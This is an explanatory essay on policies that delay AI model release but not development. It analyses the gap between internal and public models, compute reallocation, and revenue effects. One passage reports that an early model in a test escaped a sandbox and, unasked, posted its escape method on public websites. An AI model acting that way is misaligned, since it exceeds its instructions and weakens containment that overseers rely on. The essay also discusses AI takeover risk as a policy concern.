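# Slowing AI deployment while capability development continues

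## Building a model, using it inside the company, and releasing it

A selective AI slowdown is a policy, or a company's choice, that delays the release or use of AI models without delaying their development. Under such a policy, a company may have to run tests, build safeguards or wait for government approval before it sells access to a model. Its researchers can still train stronger models and use them in their own work.

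Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined major laws and bills of 2025 in the United States and the European Union and found that they focus mainly on models offered to outside users. This focus comes from product safety. A car maker crash-tests a car before selling it, and a drug company runs clinical trials, because most of the danger falls on whoever uses the product. METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, doubts that AI resembles such products. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a company can put outsiders at risk just by using a powerful model internally or by holding one that thieves might steal.

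A rule that applies only when a model is released may take effect late. Some researchers suspect that it can also do harm, because it keeps the strongest models from the public without slowing development. Others think delaying release is still worthwhile.

### From training to everyday use

A company trains a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large quantity of text, code and other data. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. During training, the company saves versions of the model, called snapshots, and it often keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for its own research. "Development" here means training and the research that makes the next model more capable.

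The next stage is internal deployment, which Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Employees use the model to write code, analyse experiments or generate training data. The company may give it more freedom than any customer's copy would have. Kwon and Casper list access to private code and the ability to launch training runs as examples. The company may also relax the safeguards because the users are known employees. Outsiders see almost none of this beyond what the company decides to publish, because an internal model doesn't attract the user complaints, press coverage and independent research that a product on sale does.

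In a limited release, the company lets chosen outside partners, such as security firms, use the model. A public release makes the model available to ordinary customers through a product, a paid interface for programmers, or a download of the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

Even after a model is released, people have to adopt it. When Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, put its model Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026, it promised subscribers only two weeks of use at no extra cost, because it could not predict whether its computers would meet demand. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also cites a report from the payments company Stripe, which had early access, that the model made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day. The same work would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This result comes from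 one well-prepared customer, and it gives little idea of how long an ordinary firm would need to get anything similar.

Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Fable 5, on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour safety review, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The public first heard of the model through a data leak in March, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). In April, Anthropic announced the model and gave access only to selected partners, for defensive security work. Fable 5, a successor of the same class, was released to the public on June 9, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview.

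Anthropic's staff used the model during those 105 days. Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, although Anthropic estimated that the company's overall research progress had less than doubled. Anthropic also counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them. A rule about public release would not have affected this internal use and testing.

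### What counts as a selective slowdown

The term needs some fencing off, because people use "slowing AI" for several different things.

A pause in training is nearly the opposite of a selective slowdown. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its makers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay affects a model that does not yet exist, and Anthropic could still sell models it had already trained.

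A slowdown of everything would hold back research and internal use, and therefore release. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants something like this, with a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Someone can favour this and still oppose a selective slowdown, and there is some sign that Lifland's colleagues in the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, hold both views.

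A selective slowdown also differs from slow adoption that nobody ordered. A hospital may take two years to buy a new system because its budget is fixed and its staff are busy. Its patients go without the system in the meantime, much as they would under a ban, but no one can end the wait by repealing a rule. A regulator's order forbidding the hospital to use a model already on the market would be a selective slowdown, because the definition covers delays to use as well as to release.

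In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) classifies delays by whether they block external deployment, internal deployment or further training. annawang favours a fixed period in which a company may test a new model but not use it for internal work, while training continues. This would presumably slow development as well as deployment, because employees would do research more slowly without their best research tool.

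Real releases are messier than these categories, and three kinds cause trouble.

A company can give selected partners access to a model without making it public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the Mythos partner programme, names eleven outside organisations and mentions over 40 more. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay that gives the fullest statement of the worry about selective slowdowns, does not count partner access as a release and guesses that it misses most of the benefits of a public one. The classification seems right, because the internal-public gap is the difference, in capability or in time, between a company's best internal model and the best one the public can use, and partner access does not narrow it. Whether partner access misses most of the benefits is less clear. A few dozen well-chosen organisations might deliver a large share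 of the benefit from repaired software, but they can do much less for public understanding of what the models can do.

A model released with some abilities blocked is harder to classify as released or withheld. The public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a separate detection system flags a customer's request to Fable 5 as concerning cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such substitution, but a biologist could still be diverted repeatedly, since Anthropic initially diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. It seems most reasonable to say that the company released the model for most purposes and withheld it for a few. The gap between what the public and restricted versions can do therefore depends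 on the subject. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6% for the current public version and 75.3% for the restricted one. The gap is very wide in offensive hacking, where Anthropic says its safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the test tasks.

In the remaining case, a company keeps selling an old model while using its replacement internally. This counts as slowing deployment even though customers lose nothing they had and the company may not announce it. The practice is not new, since OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports that of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the point, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research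 internal and only a fifth expected public release. One participant described a commercial version, in which a company never sells its large model but uses it to train cheaper ones, and sells those. The motives there are cost and fear of copying, not safety, but the definition doesn't depend on motive because the gap between what the company has and what it releases is the same.

A company that is still training a model has not withheld it, but training has no clear end. The version of Mythos Preview that staff received in February differed from the one that partners later used, because Anthropic kept adjusting the training. A delay therefore looks longer when counted from the first usable snapshot than from the last. Definitions of "internal" also differ. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model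 that does sensitive work inside a company, even if customers can buy it too. This definition suits the study of internal risk, which continues after release, but Apollo Research's narrower definition works better for measuring a gap between insiders and the public.

### The worry in four premises

With the terms settled, the argument against selective slowdowns comes down to four premises:

1. Development continues while the delay lasts.
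2. The public gets models later than it otherwise would.
3. The gap that results causes harm.
4. That harm is greater than the harm the delay prevents.

All four conditions have to hold. If delayed release cost a company so much revenue that it trained its next model later, development would slow too, and the gap might stay small. A model may also be released late for reasons unrelated to policy. Anthropic attributes its decision on Mythos Preview largely to the model's hacking skills, but it also charged partners two and a half times what it later charged for Fable 5. At that price, the model might have reached few ordinary customers anyway.

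The claim that the gap between development and release itself causes harm needs the most argument. Supporting it requires identifying a harm that earlier release would have avoided. METR lists model theft, misuse by employees and models pursuing unintended goals. These dangers exist before release, which shows that a check at release misses some risks. But they do not show that delaying release makes anything worse, since thieves can also steal a model that is on sale.

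*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too, though the author says they could easily change their mind. If a company uses a model internally to automate AI research and build a stronger successor, the model's goals will shape the successor's. By the time the successor is considered for release, it may be too late to correct them. If the public can use only much older models, outsiders will not anticipate this. Independent researchers cannot study the current model, voters and officials underestimate it, and a handful of people hold abilities that no one else has. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, similarly proposes that no company use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days.

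The case for delay is that a model can do damage as soon as the wrong people can use it, and a company needs time to prevent this. In that time it can test the model and build safeguards, while others repair whatever the model could attack. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model with Mythos-level hacking ability. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, which gave defenders a head start. Simon Willison, a programmer with no stake in the programme, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). A week after the June statement, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered sufficient.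 Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a method that disabled them across the board, though a UK government institute had made progress towards one. Despite its criticism, METR also regards testing before release as probably necessary. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies were still worried about releasing the models they then had.

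Whether delaying public deployment is better depends a good deal on which harm is at issue. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that delay probably reduces misuse by criminals and terrorists in the short term. It says the effect is unclear over roughly one to five years, and that delay likely makes things worse after that. It argues against delay when the risk is that an AI system, or a small group controlling one, takes power. Two people could therefore agree on every date and number above and still want opposite rules, if one fears a cyberattack next month and the other fears a company building superintelligence without outside oversight.

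## How far unreleased models are ahead of released ones

The gap between internal and public models was 105 days, measured from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the sale of Fable 5. The gap can also be measured in capability, by subtracting the best public model's score from the best internal model's score on a given day. This requires scoring both models on the same scale. The research group Epoch AI makes one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI, and can score unreleased models on it.

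### Why months and points come apart

On a graph of index scores over time, a company's internal models form one line and its public models form a lower one. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the capability gap. While progress is steady, the gap equals the lag multiplied by the slope, so either can be calculated from the other. When the lines get steeper, the same lag means a larger gap.

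Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best public score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, if a company releases its models three months late, its unreleased models score about 3.5 points higher than the ones its customers can use. If scores rose 1.9 times as fast, the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic, the gap would be about 6.7 points.

METR measures the length of the longest tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. This length grows exponentially. If it doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, a three-month lead multiplies it by 2^(3/7), or about 1.35. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which raises the multiple to about 1.8.

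| Lag before release | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 1.9 times that rate | Task-length ratio, doubling every 7 months | Task-length ratio, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 6.7 points | 1.35 | 1.78 |
| 6 months | 7.0 points | 13.3 points | 1.81 | 3.17 |

A company would have to cut its lag from three months to about seven weeks to keep the gap at 3.5 points through such a speed-up. The index figures are only illustrative, since the 14-point figure is for the best public models from all developers and the factor of 1.9 is for Anthropic alone.

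Whether to measure the gap in time or in capability depends on the harm. Time matters to a team repairing software before criminals get a new hacking tool. A legislator who judges AI by trying the public version is misled by the difference in capability, even if that difference developed in only a few weeks.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The factor of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The AI news site Bot Mutiny describes the assessment in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it was given free use of Anthropic's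 models.

METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmark data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the lower estimate may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Its overall judgment was "around twice", though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration.

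For a three-month lag, the factor of 1.4 implies a gap of 4.9 points and the factor of 2.8 implies 9.8. The evidence is fairly good that a month's delay now leaves the public further behind than it used to, but rather poor on how much further. Additional progress is also hard to measure on this scale because Anthropic's models are nearing full marks on many of the tests. The tests consist of well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain.

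METR measured the pace of progress rather than the size of the gap, but its result depends partly on models the public could not use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including the internal models rules out that interpretation and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The gap had therefore hidden some of the evidence that progress was accelerating.

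### Brinton's estimate of five points

METR's chart plots Anthropic's public models beside snapshots of its internal ones, dating each snapshot by the day most employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a short post from November 2026, Brinton used the chart to calculate the gap between internal and public capability for each day from late February, when staff received the early Mythos Preview, to late September. The gap averaged about 5 AECI points. The average rises to 5.4 if one counts the weeks in summer when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 under a US government order, and another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

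Five points is a noticeable difference. Fable 5.2 beat the previous best model by five points when it set a record of 174 on Epoch's public index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If AECI points are worth about the same as Epoch's, Anthropic's employees were on average one record-setting release ahead of its customers. Five points of progress takes about 4.3 months at 14 points a year, or 2.3 months at the faster rate.

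Brinton's starting date probably pushes the average up, because a much stronger model had just arrived inside the company. An average over several years would include quieter periods. METR's way of dating the snapshots would pull the average down if a small group of researchers had a model before most employees did, because the gap would then have opened earlier than the chart suggests.

The chart also covers only Anthropic. Whenever OpenAI or Google sold a better model than Anthropic did, Anthropic's lead over what the public could buy was smaller than Brinton's figure. A single score also can't reflect the safeguards on Fable 5, which leave the public much further behind in hacking than in most other subjects. Five points is still the best available estimate because it rests on scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but it can't be assumed to be typical of the industry.

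### What insiders report and what the models have produced

Accounts from employees suggest a larger gap but give no figure. On November 24, Mills reported in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. The story draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of those debates were about whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only.

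With that many sources, the stronger models probably exist. The size of the difference is less clear, because "far more powerful" could describe five points or twenty, and people who are alarmed by a model may well choose the stronger phrase. The companies' replies don't settle it either. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only two weeks before the story, so if the sources are right, the company already had a better model in use, and a new release does not bring the gap close to zero.

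Published results are firmer evidence because outsiders can check them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills adds that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs, and that unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

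A correct proof shows what a model could do in the hands of an expert with a company's resources, but not that the public model would have failed under the same conditions. Those conditions may matter a great deal. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users can. The number is loose, but if it is even roughly right, insiders would be ahead of the public even when using the same model, and an index of model scores would not show their lead. To find out how much of the Riemann proof was due to the unreleased model, someone would have to test the public model with the same mathematician and computing budget.

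### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material that METR saw but could not describe. Anthropic says this information could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason if it is worried about a race, but readers have to trust METR's judgment. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted version when she wrote about it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

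*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

A company's public claims can be milder than what it believes. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report it published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private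 indicators. Neither version was false, but the public one was more reassuring.

The dates of internal use are hidden too, unless the company decides to publish them, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

### Whether the gap will widen

Patel expects the gap to grow in both time and capability. If progress speeds up, the capability gap will grow even when companies keep releasing models after the same number of months, because each month will bring more improvement.

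Patel argues that the gap in months will grow because of companies' incentives. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that AI research doesn't require. A company has to build filters against misuse, design interfaces, secure the model on its cloud partners' servers, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for ordinary customers' jobs, such as designing slides, which doesn't help with AI research. This work takes effort away from building the next model. Patel also thinks that AI will start to automate some white-collar jobs from end to end within a year or two. Each release might then provoke the public and the government, while internal research would not.

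Patel argues that the leading company would meanwhile have less to gain from a release, because it would make more money in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of its current models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the figures Patel relies on, which come from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and this internal use, which would leave less than 30% for customers. These figures are an investor's estimates, not the company's accounts.

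Release dates don't yet show the lag growing. It was six months for GPT-4 and 15 weeks from Mythos Preview to Fable 5. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Patel's argument works best for a company that no longer needs its customers' money, but Anthropic recently went public and has investors who will want to see revenue.

This is weaker evidence against the part of the forecast about capability. At the pace METR measured, models improve about as much in 15 weeks as they did in 28 weeks in 2024 and most of 2025. A company can therefore release its models in nearly half the time, and the released models will still be about as far behind its unreleased ones.

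The record of past lags also omits the case that worries Patel most, in which a company uses a model for a year and never sells it, because a lag has an end date only if the company eventually releases something as good. Brinton's method counts such models because it compares scores on a given day, but it needs the internal scores, and the ones Brinton could use stop in late September.

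## Whether holding back deployment also slows development

The argument against selective slowdowns assumes that development continues while customers wait. It may not, because lost sales could leave a company short of money for its next model. But development could also speed up, because the chips that would have run the new model for customers can run experiments instead. A company can reassign its chips quickly, whereas lost sales take much longer to reduce the number of chips it has.

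### An exchange from December 2022

People were arguing about this before the current boom. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) urged people who fear advanced AI to consider slowing it, by means ranging from persuading researchers to change fields to limiting the supply of chips. In *Katja Grace*, peterhartree (2022) linked to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the argument took place in the comments.

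Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, commented that Grace had used one name for very different things. He would use "slowing down AI" only for reducing the rate at which peak or average capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. Seo Sanghyeon replied that holding back deployment would also reduce that rate, "via reduced funding". Seo asked whether Brundage rejected the claim that restraint cuts funding or the claim that less funding slows improvement.

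Brundage questioned both steps in his reply on December 25. He argued that computing had become cheaper mostly for other reasons, such as general progress in semiconductors and demand from video games, and that investment in AI research depended only loosely on deploying the strongest models. DeepMind, for example, helped Google with things like speech synthesis, and Google reportedly treated it as a long-term investment. Brundage also said that companies could show much more restraint without stopping deployment altogether. He warned several times that all this might change.

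Much of it did. ChatGPT had been out for less than four weeks when Brundage wrote. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), ChatGPT's success set off an investment boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. OpenAI's compute (computing power) then grew about fourfold a year. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* now describes a loop very like Seo's, in which "revenue funds the next wave of compute".

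Brundage's reply still has some force. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so a good deal of the demand that funds better chips comes from elsewhere. Google and Meta can also pay for AI research with advertising revenue, so Seo's argument applies much less to them than to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How much research depends on sales

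OpenAI's revenue covered about 38% of its costs in 2025, and it needed outside capital for the rest. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, taken from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public.

Anthropic's customers now cover far more of its costs. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's share prospectus, reports revenue of $16.96 billion and compute costs of $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Over nine months, the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. The company has spent little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand.

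OpenAI needs customers even though investors pay most of its bills. Epoch AI expects investors to fund compute in steps, using the returns from deployed products to decide whether to pay for the next step. A company that released nothing for years would have to persuade investors some other way, perhaps with internal test results.

Investors have reacted calmly to one delay so far. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when it announced its delay in pretraining, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's current models stayed on sale, so the delay did not threaten near-term revenue. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had also spread that weekend and may have moved the price. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how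 investors would react to a long delay in release.

Customers react faster. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with rivals', though he also mentions unpopular data-retention terms and seasonal effects. Sacra describes customers moving work between Anthropic and OpenAI as each release changes which company's model is best. A company that delays a release alone can therefore expect to lose business within months, but the loss may not be crippling, since Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in a bad quarter.

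If a law delayed every company's releases, customers would have fewer alternatives, so each company would lose less revenue than if it alone had chosen to delay. The lost revenue would therefore slow each company's development less.

### What the freed chips could do

Grace complained that people in AI safety treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited. A small model helps avoid that mistake when considering how much holding back deployment slows development.

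If a company uses a share s of its compute to serve customers, it has a share 1 − s left for research. Moving all of its compute to research would multiply research compute by 1/(1 − s). If s were one half, research compute would double.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and that research had taken a larger share the year before. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* uses a figure of 40% for serving customers. Anthropic's accounts do not separate the two uses. The investor's letter that Patel relied on implies less than 30%.

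Doubling research compute less than doubles the speed of research, because research also depends on people and ideas. In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, a company with ten times less research compute progresses about six times more slowly in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If speed follows a fixed power of compute, that power is log 6 / log 10, or about 0.78. Doubling research compute then multiplies speed by 2^0.78, or about 1.7, with a range of 1.5 to 1.9 from the ends of the interval. If s, deployment's share of the chips, is 30% instead of one half, moving all of those chips to research would multiply speed by only about 1.3.

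This calculation takes an estimate of the slowdown from losing chips and reverses it to estimate the speedup from gaining them. That may overstate the speedup, since a company that suddenly has twice as many chips may not have twice as many experiments worth running. The simulation also spreads the change evenly over experiments, automated researchers and training, and holds compute constant afterwards. It mostly covers a period when AI already does much of the research. For a cut two years before AI can fully take over coding, the median slowdown is closer to fivefold, which implies that doubling compute would speed up development by a factor of about 1.6.

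Assuming that the company moves all its serving chips is a much larger exaggeration, because it would have to stop selling every model to do that. An ordinary release delay frees only the extra capacity that the new model would have used, since the older models stay on sale and still use chips. That capacity could be large, given Anthropic's doubts about meeting demand for Fable 5. If it were a fifth of the serving chips, and s were one half, research compute would rise by 20% and speed by about 15%. The fifth is only an illustration, but a rise of that kind in research compute is more realistic than a doubling.

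Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that AI companies may not control the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run their models for cloud customers. If they don't, they can't move those chips to research. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work across several kinds of chip and several suppliers. This should make the chips it does control easier to move.

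The company would also have a strong reason to move its chips to research. Anthropic must pay for much of its compute even if demand falls (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic has contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of that amount. Once a company has to pay for a chip anyway, using it for research costs little more than the electricity, and possibly not even that.

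A company that delays a release can choose whether to use the spare chips for research that makes its models more capable. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that automated AI research, the use of AI to build better AI, is the core of its business plan. But as part of its recent training delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to alignment and other safety work. If it also used spare chips for safety work, delaying a release would not speed up its next model.

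### When lost revenue catches up

Suppose a company's compute would normally quadruple each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. A delay in release multiplies its research compute by m at once but cuts the yearly growth factor from 4 to g. After t years, its research compute is

m × (g/4)^t

times what it would have been without the delay. This falls below 1 after ln m / ln(4/g) years. If the company moves all its serving chips (m = 2) and its compute then doubles each year instead of quadrupling, it loses half its relative position every year, and the advantage is gone after one. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, with s at one half.

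| Yearly growth of compute after the delay begins | All serving chips move to research (m = 2) | One fifth of serving chips move (m = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 62 months | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 29 months | 8 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 3 months |
| No growth | 6 months | Under 2 months |

Some combinations of row and column are more likely than others. A company that stopped all sales would lose far more revenue than one that kept back only its newest model, so the 62 months in the top row is unrealistic. The more plausible combinations are a large transfer of chips with a steep fall in growth, or a small transfer with a mild fall. Both give roughly 6 to 16 months.

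At that point, the company has less research compute than it would have had, but its models may still be better, because it did more research earlier. If speed follows compute as described above, the lead in capability lasts a little over twice as long as the table shows.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give reason to expect a shorter lead. They observe that research compute and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and that ideas become harder to find. It follows that the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of research compute. If compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, its exponential growth rate halves, and so does that of task length.

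In the model, a single doubling of research compute moves a company ahead but does not permanently speed up its progress. At fourfold growth a year, a doubling equals six months of growth. So even a company that gave all its serving chips to research would gain at most about half a year, and would lose that gain at roughly the dates in the table.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, in which AI researchers keep improving AI on a fixed number of chips. They tested the link between compute and task length on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found it roughly as predicted, with some levelling off at the top, but they don't consider this decisive. METR's judgment that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration makes the assumption look less safe than it did in 2025. If AI can do much of the research,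 a company short of money for new chips might keep progressing for longer than this model allows.

The table also counts only from when compute growth falls, which could be long after sales fall. At the end of September, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November, it sold roughly 956 million new shares at $83 each (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*), raising about $79 billion before fees. Its compute contracts require about $70 billion in the 12 months from the end of September. Anthropic could make those payments three times over without any sales revenue, though it would also have to pay salaries and other costs.

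Companies also have to order compute far in advance. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five, so most of the compute a company will use next year is already on order. Short-term compute is easier to give up. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of it, at high prices, in the third quarter and could presumably buy less if sales fell. Even so, lost sales would probably have most of their effect on research a year or more later. OpenAI may have less time, since its operations lost nearly $21 billion in 2025 and it would be hurt sooner if investors lost confidence.

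### What rivals gain from a release

A release also helps the developer's competitors. They can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and their engineers can use that model in their research. Forlini notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all compete with Anthropic, are also its customers. If Anthropic's staff were right that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, rivals went without a considerable advantage while Anthropic withheld the model. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes a milder version of this, in which a laboratory slows others by publishing less of its useful research.

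How much withholding a model slows a competitor depends on how far behind the competitor is. OpenAI and Google have strong internal models and lose little when Anthropic withholds one. A smaller company that relies on copying other companies' models can copy only those that have been released. In Brundage's terms, withholding probably slows average capabilities more than peak capabilities, so the company with the best model keeps advancing with fewer competitors close behind.

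A visible release can also provoke a race. ChatGPT is the largest example, because the investment that followed it paid for much of the industry's later growth in compute. On a smaller scale, Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released competing products in April and May. In September 2026, just after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

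That last case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic could only consider releasing a model it had already trained or nearly finished. Pressure from OpenAI may have brought a release forward without changing how fast anyone developed the next model.

Secrecy does not reliably keep the leading companies from speeding up either. News of unreleased models gets out, as it did with Mythos Preview, and a competitor who hears only that a rival has something much stronger may well overestimate it and speed up in response. Withholding a model is more likely to restrain investors and newcomers, who often need a product they can try before they commit money. This effect mattered a great deal in 2022, but it matters less now that the leading companies have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute.

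### Weeks, months and years

A delay of a few weeks hardly affects development. By the estimates above, a company that moved a fifth of its serving chips to research for six weeks would gain less than a week of extra progress. Postponing the work of preparing the model for customers might also save its engineers some time. The lost revenue would be too small, and would come too late, to make the company cancel an order for chips.

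Over several months, the freed chips probably still help development more than the lost sales hurt it, at least at a company with as much cash as Anthropic. Giving development a fifth of the serving chips for six months would bring it forward by about four weeks. A company acting alone would be losing customers by then, but it would mostly be using chips it had paid for or ordered before the delay began. The gain is modest and depends on the company choosing to use the freed chips for capabilities work, but it is large enough that development can safely be assumed to continue during delays like the 105 days before Fable 5 went on sale.

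After a year or two, lost revenue should start to outweigh the delay's other effects on companies that depend on AI sales. Investors would have no recent product to judge their returns by, and the orders placed before the delay would be running out. Development would then slow as well, possibly by half if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year. Seo's objection is strongest here, and a ban on new releases lasting several years would partly slow development, whether or not that was the intent.

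Holding back deployment would slow development at some companies more than others. Google could keep funding research from its other businesses, and any company that convinced investors it was close to superintelligence might raise money without selling anything new. Automated AI research could further weaken the effect by getting more progress out of the same chips. A deployment slowdown would therefore widen the gap between internal and public AI systems most if it were long and imposed on a company that no longer needed revenue from customers. The companies closest to that position are also among those with the most compute.

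## Overhang: how a delay can end in a sudden jump

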